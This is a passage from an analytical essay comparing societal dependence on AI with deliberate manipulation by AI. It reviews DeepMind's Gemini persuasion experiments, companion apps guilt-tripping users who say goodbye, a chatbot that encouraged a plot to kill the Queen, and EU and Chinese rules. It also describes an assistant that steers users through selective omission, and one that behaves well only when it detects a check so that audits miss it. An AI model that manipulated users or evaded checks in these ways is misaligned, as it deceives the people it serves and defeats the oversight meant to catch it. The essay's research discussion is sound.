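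A single firm also can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. Since 2023, the British Treasury has been able to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system as "critical third parties", which regulators can then supervise directly. Shelby expects large AI and cloud companies to be designated. The EU named its first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, so the rules affect them mostly through the companies that host their models. Both regimes exist to protect finance, so an AI supplier could become indispensable to hospitals without qualifying as critical under either.

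## Dependence compared with deliberate manipulation

Horizon's errors ruined people's lives, although nobody had designed the software to mislead anyone. People could also use AI to mislead others on purpose. Comparing that danger with dependence requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers disagree on one.

### Where persuasion ends

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Suppose an insurer uses a chatbot to sell a woman an expensive health policy. If the chatbot explains what the policy covers, the insurer is persuading her, because she can weigh the reasons. If the insurer threatens to cancel her existing cover unless she buys, it is coercing her. In both cases she can see how the insurer is trying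 to influence her. But if the insurer has worked out from her messages that she is afraid of hospitals, has the chatbot mention hospitals whenever she hesitates, and she doesn't realise why she keeps changing her mind, it is manipulating her. Susser and colleagues treat lying as a special case of manipulation.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that manipulation need not be hidden. House buyers may feel drawn to a place even when they know the estate agent baked cookies to make it smell like home. Some companies make a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what is happening. And many hidden influences are harmless, since people use mental shortcuts all day without noticing.

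The philosopher Robert Noggle has a different test. He argues that a manipulator tries to trick someone into a belief, desire or emotion that is somehow mistaken. By this test, the insurer is manipulating the woman if it is trying to make her more afraid than the facts justify. Mentioning hospital bills may be fair if she is likely to face them, and manipulative if the insurer knows she isn't. A transcript alone may not show whether the insurer was persuading or manipulating her, because the same words can do either.

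Both definitions require intent, which makes them hard to apply to automated systems. Suppose a shop uses software that tries out many versions of its website and keeps whichever sells most. The winning version has a meaningless countdown clock, but nobody at the shop chose it to trick people. Klenk would still call this manipulation. His test is whether the influence was chosen because it works, with no concern for showing people good reasons. Similarly, a company that trained a chatbot to prolong conversations could end up with one that guilt-trips users, even if nobody intended that. It seems reasonable to count such cases as manipulation, but to call manipulation deliberate only when someone intends it.

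Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether online manipulation reduces autonomy rather than assume it.

### How the two risks differ

| | Voluntary dependence | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Adopters want cheaper or better work, and nobody needs to want dependence | Someone wants to produce a particular belief or action |
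| Consent | People agree to use the system, but rarely consider whether they could later do without it | The victim may agree to something she would refuse if she understood the influence |
| Visibility | Nobody hides it, but few people measure it | The manipulator usually hides it, but may leave evidence |
| Speed | Usually months or years | Sometimes a single conversation |
| Reversibility | Depends on which skills, staff and rival suppliers remain | A false belief can be corrected, but a vote can't be taken back |
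| Blame | Spread over many sensible decisions | Falls on the manipulator, if anyone can identify them |
| Remedy | Fallbacks, practice and alternative suppliers | Bans, detection, punishment and safeguards in the AI |

People will resent limits on dependence more than a ban on manipulation, because the limits take away something they chose, while the ban takes away nothing that victims would miss. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) proposes that chatbots should sometimes stop responding after a set amount of use, because addicted people would ignore a suggestion to take a break. That might help a teenager who can't stop talking to a companion app, but it would annoy a programmer in the middle of a job.

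Bengio and colleagues separate the risks mainly by intent. They discuss manipulation under malicious use, next to cyberattacks, and loss of autonomy under systemic risks, next to the effects of AI on jobs. They find that in experiments on influence, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. They say the use of AI in scams and fraud is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. The shop with the countdown clock fits neither category well, because it has no malicious user and the harm comes from one company's website.

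### Google DeepMind's experiments

The largest recent test of manipulation comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. On investments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read six cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to push one side. For half of these people, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the other half, they specified no tactics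 and told it not to deceive anyone. Finally, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, for instance by donating part of their payment to a campaign group. The researchers explained afterwards that the group, the funds and the supplements were fictitious.

The table shows how many people who began on the opposite side ended up on the side being pushed.

| Subject | After reading cards | After Gemini with only a goal | After Gemini told to manipulate |
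|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini changed far more minds than the cards did on investments, and somewhat more on policy. On health, it beat the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate. Moving from 49 to 51 counted as changing sides, so a change could be small.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. On policy, 12% of card readers donated money, compared with just under 15% in both Gemini groups, a difference that could be due to chance. About 34% of card readers agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of the Gemini groups. On investments, 52% of card readers staked a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of the Gemini groups. On health, neither action was significantly more common in the Gemini groups.

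Manipulative tactics seemed to make little difference to how many people changed their minds about policy. Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check Gemini's policy messages for eight such tactics. It detected at least one in 30.3% of messages when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a goal. Yet almost the same number of people changed their minds in both cases. Most of the effect may therefore have come from ordinary persuasion, or just from having a conversation instead of reading cards. For investments, the researchers suggest that talking helped people engage with the technical details, which would hardly count as manipulation.

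Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds or behaviour. This doesn't prove that these tactics backfire, because Gemini may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting. People changed their beliefs more often when Gemini spoke ill of some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

The rates of manipulation are also rough, because the AI that looked for manipulative tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a deliberately difficult set. Still, the 8.8% rate is some evidence that a model with a goal will occasionally manipulate without being told to.

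The experiments could not test the kind of manipulation that worries people most, because tricking participants into seriously harming themselves would be unethical. Each participant also had only one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the experiments did not measure the influence of a chatbot that someone has used and trusted for months. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so the findings may generalize poorly to people elsewhere, even with a sample of 10,000.

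### Why these effects can't be set against those for overreliance

In the puzzle experiments, an unreliable chatbot's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by about 14 points. Gemini, when instructed to manipulate people, raised the share who changed sides on policy by 18 points. These figures measure different outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show that manipulation is slightly more powerful than overreliance.

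The puzzles had right answers, so every point lost was a mistake, but a change of opinion about farm subsidies may be an improvement. The comparison groups also differed. Those in the puzzle experiments worked alone, while those in the Google DeepMind studies read one-sided cards that were also meant to persuade. If the Google DeepMind comparison groups had read nothing, Gemini's effect would probably have looked larger. The 18 points apply only to people who disagreed at the start, whereas the 14 points apply to everyone.

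Even if the two effects were measured in the same way, they would cover only one part of the harm. A rough formula is

harm = exchanges × share in which AI misleads × share of people it changes × harm per person

The experiments estimate only the third factor, the share of misled people who change what they do, and nobody has good figures for the other three. Suppose an honest but imperfect system handles 10 million exchanges, misleads people in 1% of them, and changes what 40% of those people do, at a cost of £10 each. The total harm is £400,000. A manipulator who reaches 10,000 people, misleads all of them and changes the behaviour of 15%, at a cost of £1,000 each, does £1.5 million of harm. If the manipulator reaches only 1,000 people, the harm falls to £150,000, less than the honest system causes.

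Even an experiment that measured overreliance and manipulation perfectly would say nothing about dependence, such as how a clinic would manage in an outage.

### Whether dependence is the greater risk

One argument for seeing dependence as the greater risk is that it can arise without anyone intending harm. A manipulator has to want something, reach an audience, influence it and avoid being caught, while dependence requires only that many people keep doing what seems sensible to them. They may even like the process, since Claude's users gave higher approval than average to conversations that could disempower them.

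Dependence also gives no warning, because a clinic that cuts a radiologist's post may seem to perform just as well until its AI system has an outage. People who discover that someone has manipulated them tend to complain, and a journalist or a court may then find the instructions behind the manipulation. But successful manipulation can stay hidden too, and we hear mainly about failed attempts.

However, people can notice that they depend on something and adapt. The US Defense Department replaced its AI supplier in about seven months once it had a reason to. Short outages do little harm and can warn everyone else, but the warning helps only if they look at what stopped working and fix it.

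The best argument for worrying more about manipulation is that an adversary aims for the worst outcome. Suppose a ministry makes 1,000 decisions with the help of AI, and a mistake would cost £10 million in one of them and £1,000 in each of the others. An accidental error in a random decision costs about £11,000 on average. An adversary who knows which decision matters most will target it and do about 900 times as much damage. Unlike a software fault, an adversary can also respond to defences, and might switch to smaller decisions if the ministry starts checking its largest ones.

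So dependence will probably affect far more people, but a single act of manipulation can do much more damage than a typical accident. Which risk is greater overall depends on how many capable adversaries there are and how well organisations maintain their fallbacks. The evidence doesn't settle either question, so the claim that dependence is worse is a guess, though a reasonable one for a country with few enemies and many closed posts.

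### Sudden and accumulating disasters

People who study the worst outcomes of AI have mostly imagined a single catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis that an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by AI far more capable than people, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts it with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

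Dependence fits the accumulative hypothesis easily. Closing any one staff post does little harm, but as more posts close, an ordinary outage that would once have meant a difficult week may eventually stop a hospital from working. Gradual disempowerment is a similar idea but doesn't need a trigger such as an outage, since people could lose their influence without any collapse.

Manipulation belongs with the accumulative risks rather than the decisive ones. It is the first problem in the imagined world of 2040 that Kasirzadeh uses to illustrate the accumulative hypothesis. In that world, AI-generated fakes and personalised propaganda pollute public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible. Attacks on household devices grow into attacks on power grids, surveillance spreads, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another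 worse. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, not that it is likely. Its likelihood depends heavily on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose new disruptions add 5 points of damage a year, and each year society repairs a fifth of whatever damage has built up. Damage stops growing at 25 points, because repairs then equal new damage. If society repairs only a tenth each year, damage levels off at 50. If a collapse begins at 40 points, it happens only in the second case.

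Dependence and manipulation could both slow down repairs, which is probably the most useful way to think about them together. A society that depends on AI may lack people who can fix what breaks, and widespread manipulation may leave people unable to agree on what is broken.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticise Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI. She argues that their model would be more complicated if it included other ways a catastrophe could happen. For example, a ban on the most powerful AI systems might prevent a decisive catastrophe but do little about hospitals whose staff have forgotten how to work without existing systems.

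### Manipulating people who no longer check

Someone who has stopped checking an AI system is an easy target for anyone who later gains control of it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that manages its user's calendar, email and messages, and might steer her decisions by presenting information selectively. Suppose it has booked her travel for two years and always found good hotels, so she has stopped checking its choices. A new owner then makes it favour hotels that pay commission. It can do this without lying, by describing three of those hotels accurately and leaving out a better one.

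People in the puzzle experiments usually followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which suggests this might work well. They did so less often when they had money at stake and got immediate feedback, but a travel assistant's user gets almost no feedback, because she never sees the hotel she missed.

Mirsky and colleagues warn against confusing unreliable AI with strategic deception. The difference matters for anyone who checks a system by sampling its output. If an AI assistant makes random errors in 5% of bookings, a check of 60 bookings has about a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. If someone has told the assistant to behave well whenever it detects a check, the same check may reveal nothing.

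Dependence also makes it harder to escape manipulation after discovering it. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account. But knowing about it helps only if they have another way to decide. A clinic might learn that its software recommends too many follow-up scans because the supplier also sells scanners. It can ignore the unnecessary recommendations if it has enough radiologists to identify them, but otherwise it may have to keep following them all.

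Emotional dependence may have a similar effect. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) repeats the claim that the more emotionally dependent people are on someone, the easier they are to exploit and manipulate. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a book about manipulative people, not from an experiment with chatbots. Krook also describes a British man who planned to kill the Queen. His chatbot reassured him that he wasn't mad, that he would succeed and that he and the chatbot would be together forever. This was an extreme case of a chatbot agreeing with someone who trusted it. Krook counts it as manipulation, although apparently nobody had intended it.

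### Companions that keep people talking

A company that sells a hospital software for reading scans may be glad that the hospital depends on it, but the software still has to read scans. The maker of a companion app sells the relationship itself, so it can profit directly from users who find it hard to leave.

The clearest evidence that such apps manipulate users comes from how they respond to goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The companion answered roughly 40% of them with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with American adults, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages as a neutral goodbye did. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.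 They noticed the manipulation, and the pushier replies made them more inclined to stop using the app.

This shows that some apps use manipulative tactics that prolong conversations. It doesn't show that the tactics make people dependent, because that would require following users for much longer. It also doesn't show whether the companies designed the replies or the AI picked them up from human writing. In either case, by Klenk's test, a company that saw the effect and kept the replies because they worked would be manipulating its users.

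Longer studies can't establish what causes dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe one by Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which followed nearly 1,000 people using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, socialised less with people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. Mirsky and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence does not show that the chatbot or conversation types assigned by the researchers caused the dependence.

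In a survey of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps, Marriott and Pitardi found that addiction to the apps was associated with loneliness, fear of being judged, and several features of the AI, including its constant availability and tendency to agree. These features also make a companion pleasant, so a company could increase addiction just by improving its product. A survey of 529 people in Chinese online communities found that emotional attachment predicted addiction better than absorption in the conversation did. Chalkidis and Søgaard find it ironic that the researchers behind this second survey then advised companies to strengthen some of the qualities they had linked to addiction, such as how human the AI seems.

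None of this means that AI companions are bad for most users. A lonely person may reasonably prefer an app to having no one to talk to. The worry is that the company can see how users behave and has a reason to keep them lonely enough to come back.

### How much attention researchers pay

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI researchers have overlooked dependence. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for words linked to different risks. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety in some form, but only 10 concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction.

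A keyword count like this can easily miss papers. The published list of terms includes "over-reliance", but not "overreliance" or "automation bias". The researchers did not check all the results by hand, and they say they care more about general trends than precise numbers. Even if they missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true total would be about 100, or 0.6% of the 18,000.

The choice of conferences matters more, because NeurIPS and similar events mainly publish technical work on building and testing AI. Studies of deskilling tend to appear elsewhere. The research on Polish endoscopists, for example, appeared in a medical journal. The count shows that the subject has barely reached the conferences where AI developers publish, not that nobody is studying it.

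The search also can't show that manipulation gets more attention than dependence, because manipulation was not one of its topics. Other evidence suggests that developers, at least, pay more attention to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues list six sets of standard tests for deception, manipulation or unethical persuasion by AI, and Google published results on manipulation when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Chalkidis and Søgaard, by contrast, found little about deskilling or addiction in company documents from 2022 to 2025.

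One likely reason is that manipulation is easier to test. A developer can look for it in a ten-minute conversation before anyone buys the product. Measuring deskilling takes months and requires people willing to work without AI afterwards. Chalkidis and Søgaard mention this difficulty, along with commercial incentives and industry's influence over academic research, but say their list of reasons is based largely on their own perception.

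### The EU's AI Act

European law treats dependence and manipulation differently. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI uses that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans using AI to exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

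Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that addiction escapes this ban because companies don't intend it. That may not follow, since the article covers techniques with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour. A companion app that used guilt to stop people leaving might well be covered. An app that people can't give up because it is kind and always available probably wouldn't be, and a useful tool for reading scans certainly wouldn't.

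Krook also doubts that the ban will prevent the damage from months of conversation with a chatbot, though he acknowledges that it covers significant harm that builds up over time. Each message can look harmless while together they worsen someone's depression. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to AI, but Krook considers this inadequate because people can become attached to something they know is a machine, and some evidence suggests that such labels make them trust it more.

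The Act's main provision on overreliance is Article 14, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The experiments suggest that awareness is a weak defence. The students in the flight simulator knew that their monitor could be wrong, and physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. A stronger rule would require organisations to plant a few errors, under safe conditions, and record how many their staff catch. Article 14 also gives overseers the power to stop a system but does not require the organisation to be able to manage without it, so a benefits office could comply even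 if nobody there dared to use the stop button.

Even these modest duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment left the ban on manipulation in force.

China has gone further on emotional dependence. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, its internet regulator and other agencies announced provisional measures in 2026 for AI services that imitate people. The measures include assessing users' mental health, limiting how long they can use the services, and reminding them that they are talking to a machine. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the exact scope is unclear. Rules about AI companions would not help a hospital that can't read its scans without AI.
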